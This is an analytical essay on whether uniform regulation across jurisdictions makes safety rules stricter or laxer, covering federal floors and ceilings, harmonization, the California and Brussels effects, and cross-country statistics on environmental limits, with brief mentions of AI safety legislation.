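# Does regulatory uniformity raise or lower the stringency of safety requirements?

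## What counts as a uniform rule and what counts as a stricter one

Regulatory uniformity means that the same requirement applies, in law or in fact, across several jurisdictions, such as the states of the United States or the member countries of the European Union (EU). Stringency means how demanding a requirement is. When several governments adopt a single safety rule, it may be close to the strictest of their previous levels, close to the weakest, or somewhere in between. Lawyers, economists and political scientists disagree about which outcome to expect. The question matters because a national or international standard can displace stricter local rules, and legislators now face it as they draft safety rules for companies that develop artificial intelligence.

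Uniform rules in European environmental law have been both strict and lax. The EU set common limits on car exhaust close to the levels of its greener members, notably Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark. Its common rules for waste disposal were near the lowest common denominator, in effect codifying what most members already required. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, took both cases from a study by Golub. Their explanation starts from the fact that a government can keep a dirty car out of its market but has no similar power over another country's landfill.

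"Uniform" and "stricter" each have several meanings, and some quarrels about uniformity turn out to be quarrels about the words.

### Text, enforcement and remaining harm

A rule is strict on paper if it sets a low limit, covers many firms and allows few exemptions. It is strict in practice if officials inspect and violators expect penalties large enough to change their behavior. One can also judge strictness by the harm that remains after the rule takes effect, such as tonnes of pollutant or number of injuries. A rule can become stricter by one of these measures and less strict by another.

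In *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, Holzinger and Knill (2005) study which policies governments adopt and leave out their effects, which many other things influence. They warn that adoption is a poor predictor of implementation. Vogel and Kagan discuss Porter's argument that rapidly industrializing countries leave their environmental laws unenforced for fear of losing ground to other poor countries. If he is right, comparing statutes would make those countries look stricter than they are. Vogel and Kagan point out that Porter offered no systematic evidence, so his argument doesn't establish that this happens, but it is a reason to be careful when comparing statutes.

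Voluntary codes show a similar gap between adoption and results. Firms in exporting countries are more likely to sign up to an environmental management code such as ISO 14001 when many firms in their customers' countries have done so. But Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, cite a growing body of research finding that such codes do little or nothing to improve the environmental performance of the firms that join.

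A fall in harm can also be weak evidence of how strict the rules are. Wheeler, who worked with the World Bank, found that air in major cities of China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States improved markedly during decades of freer trade, and he took this as evidence that competition had not lowered standards. Vogel and Kagan caution that air may get cleaner while governments, worried about competitors, still hold back from the even stricter limits their citizens want.

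Leakage is a rise in harm outside a strict jurisdiction caused by the fall in harm inside it, as when a factory responds to a strict rule by moving its dirtiest work abroad. Shoppers can also make a rule less effective. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, observes that if residents can buy a product across the border, a smaller share of the products in use will meet the home standard. He gives the example of New York, where much of the population lives a short drive from New Jersey or Connecticut.

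Some rules cannot be ranked by strictness. Holzinger and Knill argue that policies can move "upward" or "downward" only where they come in degrees, as a pollution limit does. Media regulation pursues competing goals, protection from harmful content and freedom of information, so a change that one person considers upward may be downward to another. They add that ranking policy instruments makes little sense either. A duty to publish a report and a duty to admit an inspector differ in kind, and neither can be called stricter until the purpose of the duty is specified.

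A stricter rule is also not necessarily a better one. Swire therefore proposed using "laxity" and "strictness" to describe the level of a rule and "desirability" to describe its merits. A town that keeps out a waste facility whose total benefits exceed its costs has a strict policy and, on Swire's account, probably a bad one. Revesz, a legal scholar whom Swire criticizes at length, expected competition among states to produce laxer environmental rules and thought the result would be efficient.

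### How jurisdictions come to share a rule

Uniformity can arise without a legislature requiring it. A company that sells in many places may find it cheaper to make one version that meets the strictest rule it faces than to run separate production lines. The political scientist David Vogel, interviewed for American public radio in *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (Ma and Woods, 2022), said that a firm that does not want separate products for California and the rest of the country might as well build everything to California's standards. Residents of other states then buy products built to those standards, even though their own laws have not changed.

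Governments also copy each other. They may study a foreign law and judge that it would work at home, or they may not want to be left behind. But similar laws do not prove copying, because governments that face the same problem may respond in the same way independently, which Holzinger and Knill compare to people opening their umbrellas in the same rainstorm.

Harmonization is more deliberate, with governments negotiating and binding themselves to give their rules the same content. Total harmonization sets one level for all countries. Minimum harmonization requires countries with weaker rules to meet an agreed level and lets the others stay above it. These commitments vary in strength. Holzinger and Knill expect EU law, which is backed by a powerful court and financial penalties, to make rules more similar in practice than most treaties do.

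In a federation, a higher government can impose a common rule. In the United States, federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. When Congress sets a floor, states may demand more but not less. ChangeLab Solutions, a nonprofit that works on public health law, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which displaces weaker state pollution standards but permits more protective ones. When Congress sets a ceiling, states may not demand more. Courts can find a ceiling even where the statute does not state one. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) notes that the Supreme Court has treated state law as an obstacle to federal goals when it frustrates Congress's wish for a uniform system or a regulatory "ceiling".

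Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that regulatory floors and ceilings affect institutions in fundamentally different ways. Under a federal floor, all fifty state legislatures can reconsider their safety requirements when new evidence appears, whereas under a ceiling only the federal government can make them stricter.

Mutual recognition is the loosest arrangement. Each government keeps its own rule but agrees to admit products that satisfy another's. Market access becomes uniform while the rules stay different, so goods made to the weakest rule can be sold throughout the market. Holzinger and Knill expect governments to lower product standards where they cannot justify keeping laxer products out, as is the case under strict mutual recognition.

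### Why similar rules need not be strict rules

Convergence means that rules grow more alike over time. Holzinger and Knill measure it by a decrease in the standard deviation, i.e., the typical distance of each country's rule from the average. The average can rise, fall or stay the same while that distance shrinks. It can also rise while the distance grows, because the leading countries move further ahead of the rest.

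So a finding that countries have converged doesn't show whether they converged upward. It is less settled whether a lack of convergence undermines the case for a race to the bottom. Kahler, another political scientist, argued that it does, because a finished race would have made every country a tax haven and none would stand out. Vogel and Kagan hold that the direction of a race is logically distinct from convergence, because some countries may move quickly while others barely move. Kahler's argument works against a finished race, but it is much weaker against one still under way, in which a few governments have cut their rules and the rest have not yet responded.

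### Products and processes

A product standard is a rule about the thing sold, such as a limit on a car's tailpipe emissions, and it binds every seller in the market wherever the factory is. A process standard is a rule about how or where someone makes the thing, such as a limit on emissions from the car factory's chimney.

Product and process standards differ in who bears the cost. A strict product standard applies to domestic and foreign firms alike, and a government can enforce it at the point of sale. Perkins and Neumayer add that World Trade Organization rules let governments ban imports that fail such a standard. A strict process standard raises costs only for local producers. The political scientist Scharpf pointed out that steel from a furnace with expensive emission controls looks and performs like steel from a furnace without them. Buyers therefore have no reason to care how the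 steel was made, and foreign producers have no reason to adopt the standard.

Swire considers what would happen if California tried to impose its factory rules on Nevada. California would have to monitor pollution in Nevada, perhaps against Nevada's wishes. A tariff to offset the difference in costs would raise suspicion that California's manufacturers had written it. Courts would probably strike the tariff down, since the US Constitution limits a state's power to discriminate against goods from other states. International trade law posed a similar obstacle in 1991, when a dispute panel ruled against an American ban on tuna caught by methods that endanger dolphins.

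The line between product and process rules is less clear in practice. The EU once tied market access to a process rule by threatening to ban furs from countries that allowed leg-hold traps, and Vogel and Kagan report that the threat influenced Canada more than the United States. Golub's list of weakly harmonized process standards includes rules on detergents and the content of fuel oil, though both are products. His contrast between strict product rules and weak process rules is therefore probably a little too sharp, but the broad pattern fits what Scharpf and Swire would predict.

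### The California, Delaware and Brussels effects

Vogel described the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), which argued that free trade does not inevitably weaken health and environmental rules. In his account, when a large, wealthy jurisdiction adopts a strict product standard, its trading partners must meet it to keep their export markets. Consumer and environmental groups in the exporting countries then ask for the same protection at home, and exporters who already comply have less reason to resist. Vogel added that strict rules can give domestic producers an advantage, because they often find compliance easier than foreign rivals do. His main example was California's car emission limits, which Congress later adopted for the whole country. He confined the effect largely to products and took no general position on whether the stricter rules were desirable.

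Later writers used the term "California effect" more broadly. Golub, for example, found one inside the EU, although the stricter rules reached the other members through EU legislation. Vogel and Kagan reserve the term for cases in which market forces spread the stricter rules. By that definition, the car exhaust limits count only in part, because German market power started the process and a political body finished it. A large market is also not always enough to produce the effect. In *Trading Up in the Transatlantic Relationship*, Princen (2004) compared two EU measures that restricted, or threatened to restrict, imports from the United States and Canada. A California effect followed the data protection directive but not the ban on hormone-treated beef.

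The Delaware effect is movement in the opposite direction, toward looser rules, and its name comes from company law. An American company can take its charter from any state and do business in all of them. New Jersey and then Delaware loosened their rules to collect chartering fees, and in 1933 Justice Louis Brandeis described the contest among states as a race "not of diligence but of laxity". Cary, a law professor, condemned a "Race for the Bottom" in 1974 and called for a federal minimum. The phrase became "race to the bottom" and spread to other fields, and it now describes governments weakening their rules, or failing to strengthen them, to attract or keep business. Perkins and Neumayer call the failure to strengthen rules "regulatory chill", which is harder to detect because the law does not change.

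Company charters are an odd model for other regulation because a firm can change its charter without moving its operations, while a factory that wants laxer pollution rules has to relocate. Even for charters, the theory that states compete is disputed. Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, argue that no state except Delaware stands to gain meaningful tax revenue or legal business from chartering firms, which would leave most states with little reason to compete. Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, described continuing debates over whether states compete and which rules firms choose when they can.

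The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) coined the term "Brussels effect" in *The Brussels Effect*, an article on the EU's power to shape rules abroad. The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules to their business worldwide, and de jure when other governments write similar rules into their own law. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) presents it as an extension of Vogel's idea beyond a single federation and looks more closely at when companies find it worthwhile to behave the same way everywhere. When they do, she expects the stricter regulator to prevail, even between powers that openly disagree.

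That prediction concerns what firms do. A copied law may keep the original's form but be less strict. Companies sometimes lobby abroad for EU-style rules while working to dilute their content, according to *Reconceptualizing the Brussels Effect amidst the looming tech oligarchy*, a *Journal of Common Market Studies* post that applies the argument to the EU's data protection regulation.

### Four jurisdictions and one rule

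Whether a uniform rule counts as stricter depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose four jurisdictions of equal size, A to D, regulate the same product with strictness scores of 2, 4, 6 and 10.

| Situation | A | B | C | D | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| One rule at 6, nothing stricter allowed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
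| Floor at 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 7 | 1.7 |
| Separate rules, but firms sell the level-10 version everywhere | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The single rule raises the average slightly but cuts D's protection from 10 to 6. The floor raises the average further and leaves D at 10. Holzinger and Knill rank the two approaches the same way in general terms. They expect total harmonization to leave the average roughly where it was, since countries moving up cancel out countries moving down, and minimum harmonization to raise it. Their result for minimum harmonization assumes that the strict countries do not all relax to the minimum. If D responded to the floor by relaxing to 6, the floor and the single rule would produce the same levels of protection.

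Suppose that firms had already been selling the level-10 version in all four jurisdictions because D's market was too large to lose. On paper, the single rule at 6 still looks like a small improvement, from 5.5 to 6. But the product people use could fall from level 10 to level 6 everywhere, even in C, whose own law has not changed. Firms that have already paid to redesign may keep selling the level-10 version, but the single rule removes their legal reason to do so. The floor would have kept that reason, because D's rule would remain in force. Whether the single rule raises or lowers stringency therefore depends on whether it is compared with the old laws or with what firms were already selling.

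Population also matters. If D holds half the population and the others share the rest equally, the average person starts out under a rule of 7, so a single rule at 6 lowers stringency even on paper.

A harder comparison is with the rules that governments would eventually have adopted without uniformity. Vogel and Kagan concede that it is difficult to specify how strict national rules would have become in a less integrated world, and the same difficulty applies to any common rule. Swire describes how even a floor might lead a state to adopt a weaker rule than it otherwise would have. A coalition strong enough to pass a rule of 7 when there is no rule at all may fail to pass it once a federal rule of 5 has made the issue less urgent. If B in the example would have moved from 4 to 8 on its own, but its legislature stops at 6 because of the floor, the average is 7 with the floor and would have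 been 6.5 without it. The floor still raises the average, though B ends up with a weaker rule, and Swire thought the scenario unlikely.

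## What economic and legal theory predicts

Judging what governments would have done without a common rule requires a theory of how they act when each regulates alone. Economists and lawyers reach different answers partly because they start from different decisions. Some start with a state trying to attract a factory, others with a firm choosing how many versions of a product to make or an industry choosing which legislature to lobby.

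### Competition for business

The case for a race to the bottom rests on a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains from a choice that hurts both when both make it. Suppose that two states, East and West, share an industry worth $100 million a year in wages and taxes. If their safety rules are equally strict or equally lax, each state gets half of the industry. If one state has laxer rules, it gets the whole industry. Residents of each state value the protection of a strict rule at $30 million a year. The table gives each state's total benefit in millions of dollars a year.

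| | West keeps a strict rule | West weakens its rule |
|---|---|---|
| East keeps a strict rule | East 80, West 80 | East 30, West 100 |
| East weakens its rule | East 100, West 30 | East 50, West 50 |

East does better with a weak rule whatever West does. It gets 100 instead of 80 if West stays strict, and 50 instead of 30 if West weakens. West faces the same choice, so both weaken and get 50 each, although each would get 80 if both stayed strict. A federal floor at the strict level would give each of them 80.

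The result depends on how much residents value protection and how readily industry moves. If residents valued protection at $60 million, a state that weakened its rule while the other stayed strict would see its total fall from $110 million to $100 million, so neither would do it. If they valued protection at $30 million but a laxer rule drew only a fifth of the neighbor's industry, East would gain $10 million in business and lose $30 million in protection. East would benefit only if more than 60 percent of the neighbor's industry moved.

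Oates and Schwab described conditions under which competition among governments does no harm in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988). In their model, local governments try to attract industry in order to raise wages, and each one sets a tax on capital and a limit on total emissions. Revesz, who relied heavily on the model, lists its premises in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (1997). Capital moves freely to wherever it earns most after tax, while workers do not move. People live and work in the same place, everyone has a job, and all residents of a jurisdiction have the same tastes and skills. Every jurisdiction makes the same good for a national market, and no pollution crosses a border.

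Under these conditions each government sets a net tax of zero on capital, so firms pay just enough to cover the police, fire protection and other services they use. A higher tax would drive away capital and reduce wages by more than it raised in revenue, and a subsidy would cost more than it added to wages. Each government then allows emissions up to the point where the extra wages equal what residents would pay for cleaner air. For example, if the next 100 tonnes would add $5 million to wages, the government allows them if they would do $3 million of harm but not if they would do $6 million.

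In the table, when an industry crosses the border, one state gains a large sum and the other loses it. In the model, capital earns the same return everywhere, and the last unit that a jurisdiction attracts adds nothing to its residents' income beyond what they pay for it. Jurisdictions therefore gain nothing by taking that unit from a neighbor, and have no reason to start a race to attract industry. The resulting rules may still be lax, because they are as strict as residents want after counting the cost in wages, and that level could be high in one state and low in the next.

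In 1992 Revesz used this result to argue against the race to the bottom as a reason for federal minimum standards, and he answered his critics in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997). He treats a state as a seller of the right to locate within its borders, with its taxes and regulations as the price. Competition among sellers of most goods benefits the public, so he thinks anyone who believes that competition among states is harmful has to explain the difference. One possible difference is that a state, unlike a firm, cannot go out of business if it sets its price too low. Revesz replied that a government careless of its residents' health would be careless even if no firm could move, so the fault would lie in its politics.

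He conceded that competition can fail when the model's conditions don't hold, but argued that it can then make rules either too lax or too strict. A government that taxes capital above the cost of services, perhaps because it has no better way to raise money, gains revenue from each new factory and relaxes its pollution limit too far to attract more. A government that undercharges, perhaps because politicians like to announce big new plants, loses money on each plant and so has a reason to make its limit too strict. The economists Markusen, Morey and Olewiler also found that competition could make rules too lax or too strict in industries where large-scale production is cheaper; a federal floor would correct only the lax ones.

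Revesz's last argument is that a federal rule in one field pushes competition between states into another. Suppose State 1 has weak environmental rules and strong worker safety rules, State 2 has the opposite, and firms are content to stay where they are. A federal law then requires strong environmental rules in both. Nothing changes in State 2, but State 1 becomes more expensive for firms and may relax its worker safety rules to keep them. The uniform rule would then have made environmental rules stricter and worker safety rules weaker. Revesz concluded that only federal control of all regulation and taxation would end such a race, and he called race-to-the-bottom arguments "frontal attacks on federalism".

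Much of this dispute is about whether strict rules are desirable. Both Revesz's account and his opponents' imply that a federal floor above the level states would choose raises stringency in the field it covers. Of his arguments, the one about displaced competition bears most directly on stringency, but it holds only if states were already competing through lax rules.

Daniel Esty (1996), in *Revitalizing Environmental Federalism*, replied that the comparison with a market fails because states act strategically. A small seller takes the market price as given, but a state may gain more from the business it attracts by slightly cutting its standard than it loses in environmental quality. Revesz answered that a seller can gain by undercutting only if the going price was too high, which would mean that the states' rules had been too strict and that the right federal law was a ceiling on strictness.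 His answer works for a market with many small sellers. It does not fit East and West, which are each large enough to win a whole industry and both lose by leaving a starting point that suited them. Revesz accepted elsewhere that a firm with market power can extract a rule that is too lax. The dispute is therefore partly about how many states compete for a given plant and how large the plant is, which neither side had measured.

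Esty also thought it would be better to move competition from environmental policy, where harms may be irreversible and hard to measure, to fields where voters can compare costs and benefits more easily. Revesz pointed out that uncertainty can also help, because two players in a prisoner's dilemma who misjudge the payoffs may no longer see a reason to betray each other.

In *State Environmental Standard-Setting* (1997), Kirsten Engel surveyed people who set or influenced state environmental rules. Nearly a third of the regulators said that their state had altered a standard when another state had a laxer one, and somewhat fewer said the same about a stricter one. A substantial minority of states relaxed their rules to attract industry. Earlier studies had found that environmental rules made little difference to where firms locate, so Engel concluded that states were giving up environmental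 quality for no economic gain. In effect, they were acting as if the whole industry in the table would move when only a small part of it would.

Revesz objected that the relaxed rules might have been too strict to begin with, that a small effect on location is still an effect, and that the survey did not cover firms expanding existing plants. If the rules were too strict, relaxing them may have been desirable, but it still lowered stringency. The survey is better evidence that officials watch other states than that rules decline overall, since many of the same officials reported responding to stricter neighbors.

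### One version or several

A factory owner can escape a strict process standard, but not a strict product standard, by moving. A firm that faces a strict product standard in one market has to decide whether to make a second, cheaper version for other markets.

Let *c* be the extra cost per unit of meeting the strict rule, *q* the number of units that the firm sells in lax markets, and *F* the fixed cost of a second version, such as separate design, tooling and testing. If the firm sells the strict version everywhere, it spends *c* × *q* more than the law requires. If it makes two versions, it spends *F*. It therefore sells the strict version everywhere when

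*c* × *q* < *F*.

Suppose a strict rule in one market adds $200 per unit, a firm sells 1 million units in markets with laxer rules, and making a second version for those markets would cost $300 million. Selling the strict version everywhere costs an extra $200 million, which is less than making two versions, so buyers in the lax markets get the strict product. If the rule adds $400 per unit, selling one version costs an extra $400 million, so the firm makes two. The break-even point is $300 per unit. A very demanding rule may therefore protect fewer people than a moderately demanding one, because firms sell the strict version only where it is required.

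The size of the strict market, usually the first thing people mention about California or the EU, affects whether the firm sells there at all, but it does not appear in this inequality. Say the firm earns $1,000 per unit before compliance costs and sells 500,000 units in the strict market. With a compliance cost of $200 per unit, it earns $400 million there, spends an extra $200 million on its units elsewhere, and comes out $200 million ahead. If it sold only 200,000 units in the strict market, it would earn $160 million there, less than the $200 million that the single version costs it elsewhere, so it would do better to leave, and the rule would have no effect on products in other markets.

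Anu Bradford's five conditions for the Brussels effect cover both decisions:

- **Market size.** The market must be so valuable that foreign firms would rather comply than leave.
- **Regulatory capacity.** Officials need the expertise to write workable rules and the power to fine violators or exclude their goods. Without these, a firm can sell the lax version in the strict market too.
- **Strict rules.** The jurisdiction must want rules that are tougher than those elsewhere. A firm that meets the toughest rule can usually sell anywhere, which is not true of a firm that meets a middling one.
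- **Inelastic targets.** The rule must apply to something that cannot easily leave. Consumers in Europe stay there when product rules tighten, whereas capital may move to another financial center.
- **Non-divisibility.** The firm must find it impossible or too expensive to behave differently in different markets.

The first four conditions explain why a firm obeys EU rules in Europe, and only non-divisibility explains why it obeys them elsewhere. The inequality describes economic non-divisibility. Non-divisibility can also be technical, as when a company cannot separate European data from the rest, or legal, as with mergers. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell after American authorities had cleared it with conditions. The deal collapsed everywhere because the companies could not merge in America while remaining separate in Europe.

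A weak point in Bradford's account is that divisibility can change. Software can detect where a user is, and a company that can switch a feature off in one country has a very small *F*. The account also holds only if complying with the strictest rule satisfies the others. If one government requires a firm to keep certain records and another requires it to delete them, no single version complies with both.

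Duties differ in this respect even within one law. A test that a company must run once before release, such as a safety evaluation of an AI model, adds almost nothing to the cost of serving each further customer, so *c* is close to zero and the company has no reason to release an untested version elsewhere. Anyone can read a published safety report, but a company can report accidents only to one state's agency.

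The same arithmetic explains why firms that already sell the strict version everywhere may still want the strict rule removed. In the example, a federal ceiling at the lax level would save the firm $200 on each of 1.5 million units, or $300 million.

### The politics of asking for one rule

In 1985 Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued that inconsistent state regulation can lead industry to lobby for a uniform federal law. They disputed the idea that federal environmental statutes simply come from a well-intentioned Congress. Their evidence was the first significant federal air pollution laws, which they traced partly to the automobile and soft coal industries. Both industries faced state rules that were growing stricter and threatened to conflict, and wanted federal standards that would displace those rules.

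DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, develop this argument, which they call "defensive preemption," and add that state action can also lead supporters of regulation to turn to Congress. Officials in highly polluted states sought federal minimum standards for air quality because voters wanted cleaner air and the officials feared losing industry if they acted alone. Climate change is a less obvious case because the usual assumptions about regulatory races and cross-border pollution do not fit it. DeShazo and Freeman argue that state climate laws nevertheless left environmental groups unsatisfied and industry worried, so both went to Congress at the same time.

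The strictness of a federal rule should depend on what the industry and safety groups would each get without one. Suppose that each point of strictness costs an industry $100 million a year when it applies nationwide. States with 40 percent of the market have a rule of 8, and the others have a rule of 2. The industry spends $440 million a year on compliance and another $200 million on separate product lines and legal teams, so it would prefer any single national rule below 6.4. Safety groups that care about average protection now get an average of 4.4 and would prefer any national rule above that. Both sides can gain from a single rule between 4.4 and 6.4, even one that forbids states to go further. Such a rule would raise the national average but weaken protection in the strict states.

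The range of uniform rules that both sides would accept depends on the states' existing and expected rules. If no state had acted and all had a rule of 2, the industry would pay $200 million and resist anything higher. If the strict states were about to move from 8 to 10, the range would be 5.2 to 7.2. If firms already sold the level-8 version in every state, the industry would be spending $800 million, and no single rule would please both sides because safety groups would lose from any ceiling below 8. An industry's request for a uniform rule can therefore lead to more protection or less, depending mainly on how far the strict states' rules have spread through the market.

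Some firms gain from strict rules because their rivals lose more. A compliance program that costs $5 million a year adds $1 per unit for a firm that sells 5 million units and $100 per unit for a firm that sells 50,000. The larger firm may therefore support a federal rule that is stricter than anything the states had planned. Revesz thought one of the more plausible explanations of environmental law was that it gives regulated firms barriers to entry and higher profits. The benefit depends heavily on the form of the rule. The Clean Air Act sets federal emission standards for new factories and leaves most existing ones mainly to the states, which favors companies whose plants are already built. Such a rule may set strict standards but do little about the largest sources of harm.

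Regions can also seek an advantage through uniform standards. Johnston (2014) argues in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* that the older industrial states were already moving to control pollution when the federal government took over, and that they gained an advantage by imposing minimum standards on less developed and less polluted states. On this account, a federal minimum raises stringency most where there was the least pollution to control, and it is not a remedy for states' failure to act.

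Scholars also disagree about whether supporters of regulation are stronger in Congress or in the states. Esty thought environmental groups reach critical mass more easily at the national level. Revesz expected the reverse, because a national group has to combine members who want different things. Environmentalists in Massachusetts may care most about air quality and those in Colorado about water allocation, while a company with plants in both states has the same interests in Washington as in the states. Swire expected both levels of government to protect the environment less than voters wanted, but did not work out which would do worse. Because this question is unresolved, the political account gives stronger grounds for predicting that industry will ask for a federal rule than for predicting how strict the rule will be.

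The theory also explains demand for federal legislation, but Congress may not pass any. DeShazo and Freeman expected federal climate legislation with tradable emission permits soon. The House of Representatives passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

### Floors and ceilings over time

Congress can set a uniform rule in a year, but the rule may stay in force for decades. Buzbee's case against ceilings is mainly about what happens over those decades. Under a ceiling, states cannot tighten the rule themselves, so it may stay out of date for as long as the federal agency is short of money or its leaders dislike regulation.

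A ceiling also prevents states from finding out what a stricter rule would do. Suppose an industry says a new safety device will cost $200 per unit, and one state requires it anyway. If the device turns out to cost $50, the other states learn something they could not have learned from testimony. Justice Brandeis gave the classic statement of this idea in a 1932 dissent, writing that a state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country" (quoted in Glicksman 2006).

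In a later article, Buzbee asked whether exclusive federal control or overlapping state and federal control better protects resources and health over the long term. Businesses and politicians tend to prefer immediate rewards, and he saw most fights over preemption as a clash between long-term protection and industry's dislike of regulation. He added that agencies and industries had recently begun to claim that agency actions broadly displaced state law. If courts accept such claims, agency actions can create a ceiling without Congress voting on the level of protection.

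Brandeis's phrase points to a problem with the argument from experiments. A state that regulates a local landfill puts only its own residents at risk, but a large state that regulates a product may change what firms sell everywhere. In the earlier example, buyers in lax markets pay for a $200 improvement that their own legislators never required. A million buyers together lose $150 million a year if they value it at $50 each and gain $100 million if they value it at $300, but they had no vote in either case. This is probably the best argument for a ceiling, because it does not depend on firms' inconvenience. However, a ceiling creates the same problem for residents of the strict state, who are held to a level they had voted to exceed.

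Other arguments for ceilings concern cost. Revesz, who opposed most federal minimum standards, accepted that a rule serving as both floor and ceiling can be desirable for products that are cheaper to make in large numbers, because different state rules would break up the national market and raise the cost of every unit. He cited federal rules for cars and pesticides as examples. He found the argument much weaker for process standards, which do not divide the market.

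Even for products, the cost of differing state rules depends on how they differ. If fifty states set different limits on the same pollutant but measure it in the same way, a firm can meet the strictest limit everywhere, and the variety itself adds little cost. Variety becomes expensive when states require different tests, forms or labels. Congress could remove much of that expense by prescribing a common test and form while letting each state set its own limit. Revesz similarly saw a strong case for having one government assess the danger of a chemical, since repeating the science fifty times is wasteful, but a weak case for having it choose the standard for every region. Swire noted that even the argument from economies of scale had weakened as many states built large and sophisticated environmental agencies.

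Conflicting duties are a more serious problem because a firm cannot comply with them all by spending more. A federal floor does not remove a conflict between two states whose rules both exceed it. But Congress could resolve the conflict by displacing only the conflicting provisions, which is a much smaller step than forbidding all stricter state rules.

Small firms have a better claim to relief than large ones. If learning and following each state's law costs $50,000 a year, a firm of any size that sells in all fifty states pays $2.5 million a year. Legislators can exempt small firms instead of imposing a ceiling, but an exemption also lowers stringency if small firms cause much of the harm.

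Floors also have defects. Revesz gives three reasons why one level may not suit a large country: people in different regions want different amounts of protection, the same limit helps more people in a crowded area than in a sparsely populated one, and the cost of meeting it varies with terrain and climate. He accepts that a minimum level of health has some claim to be a basic right, but notes that federal law limits particular pollutants without measuring anyone's total exposure to risk. Some people may therefore remain below a decent minimum despite many separate floors.

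A floor can also move harm to places where nobody is measuring it. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited pollution in each area's air, and a state could meet the limits by encouraging factories to build taller smokestacks, which carried the pollution to its neighbors. The United States had two stacks higher than 500 feet in 1970. By 1985 it had more than 180, and 23 of them were higher than 1,000 feet. Congress restricted the practice in 1977. The example is evidence against floors tied to local conditions, which leave out harm that crosses a border, but not against floors in general. Revesz thought federal action was most justified for this cross-border harm.

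### Predictions that separate the accounts

Rising standards alone do not show which account is right. Vogel and Kagan reported that the ten essays in their volume found both continued differences among countries and movement toward stricter rules. This is evidence against a general collapse in standards, but it is compatible with regulatory chill and with efficient competition among countries that are growing richer.

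If states compete for industry by weakening their rules, each state's rules should follow those of its rivals. A state should respond more strongly when a rival weakens a rule than when a rival tightens one, and more strongly on factory rules than on product rules. Repealing a federal floor should weaken rules most where industry is most mobile. If Oates and Schwab are right, repeal should instead make state rules diverge according to local incomes and tastes, and some states should stay above the old floor. If Revesz is right that a federal environmental floor shifts competition to other policies, states where the floor raised costs most should weaken worker safety rules or cut business taxes after it takes effect, and states that already met the floor should leave them unchanged.

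The one-version account predicts that products in lax states will improve, even where the law has not changed, when a second version is expensive, but not when the strict version costs much more per unit. A race between governments gives no reason to expect either result. Under a new ceiling, firms should go back to the cheaper version if the strict one costs more per unit, but keep the strict one if most of its cost was a redesign they have already paid for.

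The political account mainly predicts when an industry will support federal rules. It predicts that the industry will oppose them while the states are inactive, ask for them once strict states have acted or are about to, and stop asking if a court strikes down the state laws. The federal car emission laws of 1965 to 1970 are the standard example. The account also predicts that Congress will choose a stricter level when the strict states hold more of the market, and that the firms supporting the law will be those with the lowest compliance costs relative to their rivals'.

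Testing Buzbee's argument requires comparing fields over a longer period. If it is correct, national rules should go longer without revision in fields with a ceiling than in fields with a floor, and under a floor, federal agencies should tend to adopt measures that a few states have already tried. If the defenders of ceilings are right, fields with only a floor should have higher prices and fewer small firms than fields with a ceiling, even after accounting for how strict their rules are.

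## Statistical comparisons of countries and states

Several of these predictions are about how one government's rules change in relation to another's, so researchers have tested them on large sets of rules from many countries or states. Rules are easiest to compare when they contain a number, such as a limit on lead in petrol. Most of the studies therefore deal with environmental law, and two of the main ones deal only with cars.

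### How often limits rose and fell

*'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* (Holzinger and Sommerer, 2011) counted every change that 24 countries made to 17 numerical environmental limits between 1970 and 2005. Twenty-one of the countries were European, and the others were the United States, Mexico and Japan. Of the 918 changes, 865 made a limit stricter and 53 made one laxer.

That is strong evidence against a general race to the bottom. But the 865 upward changes include each country's first limit, however lax. *Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008), an earlier study from the same project, reported how many of the same countries had each policy in 1970 and in 2000. The difference gives a rough count of first limits. The other upward changes should be cases in which a country tightened an existing limit.

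| Type of limit | First limits | Existing limits tightened | Limits loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, lorries and fuels (6 limits) | about 108 | about 442 | 19 |
| Emissions from large combustion plants (3) | about 61 | about 58 | 1 |
| Factory discharges into water (5) | about 83 | about 27 | 23 |
| Motorway noise and recycling targets (3) | about 33 | about 53 | 10 |

Countries tightened their limits on cars, lorries and fuels more than twenty times as often as they loosened them. This ratio understates the trend, because 16 of the 19 recorded loosenings came from a new way of testing cars for nitrogen oxides and did not weaken the rule.

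A race to the bottom is most plausible for process standards, which include limits on factory discharges into water and limits on combustion plants. The EU had no binding limits on the discharges, and once countries had set their own, they loosened them almost as often as they tightened them. For combustion plants, the EU agreed on common minimum standards in 1988, and only one country ever loosened a limit.

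The comparison is only suggestive. Holzinger and Sommerer trace most of the loosening to Mexico and to eastern European countries, which replaced old limits with realistic ones in the 1990s. Many eastern European governments had adopted extremely strict limits for their reputation and had not enforced them, so practice may have become stricter even as the written limits loosened.

### Harmonization, communication and competition

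Holzinger and colleagues asked why countries' environmental rules grew more alike. They examined 40 policies in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000, recording whether each country had the policy and, where applicable, which instrument it used and what value it set. They scored the similarity of each of the 276 pairs of countries. Average similarity rose from 4 percent in 1970 to 56 percent in 2000. Countries were more alike in which policies they had (65 percent) than in the values they set (33 percent).

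The study compared three explanations for the increase in each decade. It measured harmonization by shared EU membership and a score for joining other international bodies, weighted toward those with binding rules. It measured communication with a score based on how long two countries had belonged to the same bodies and how much those bodies' members exchanged information. It measured competition by trade between the two countries and an index of how open their economies were.

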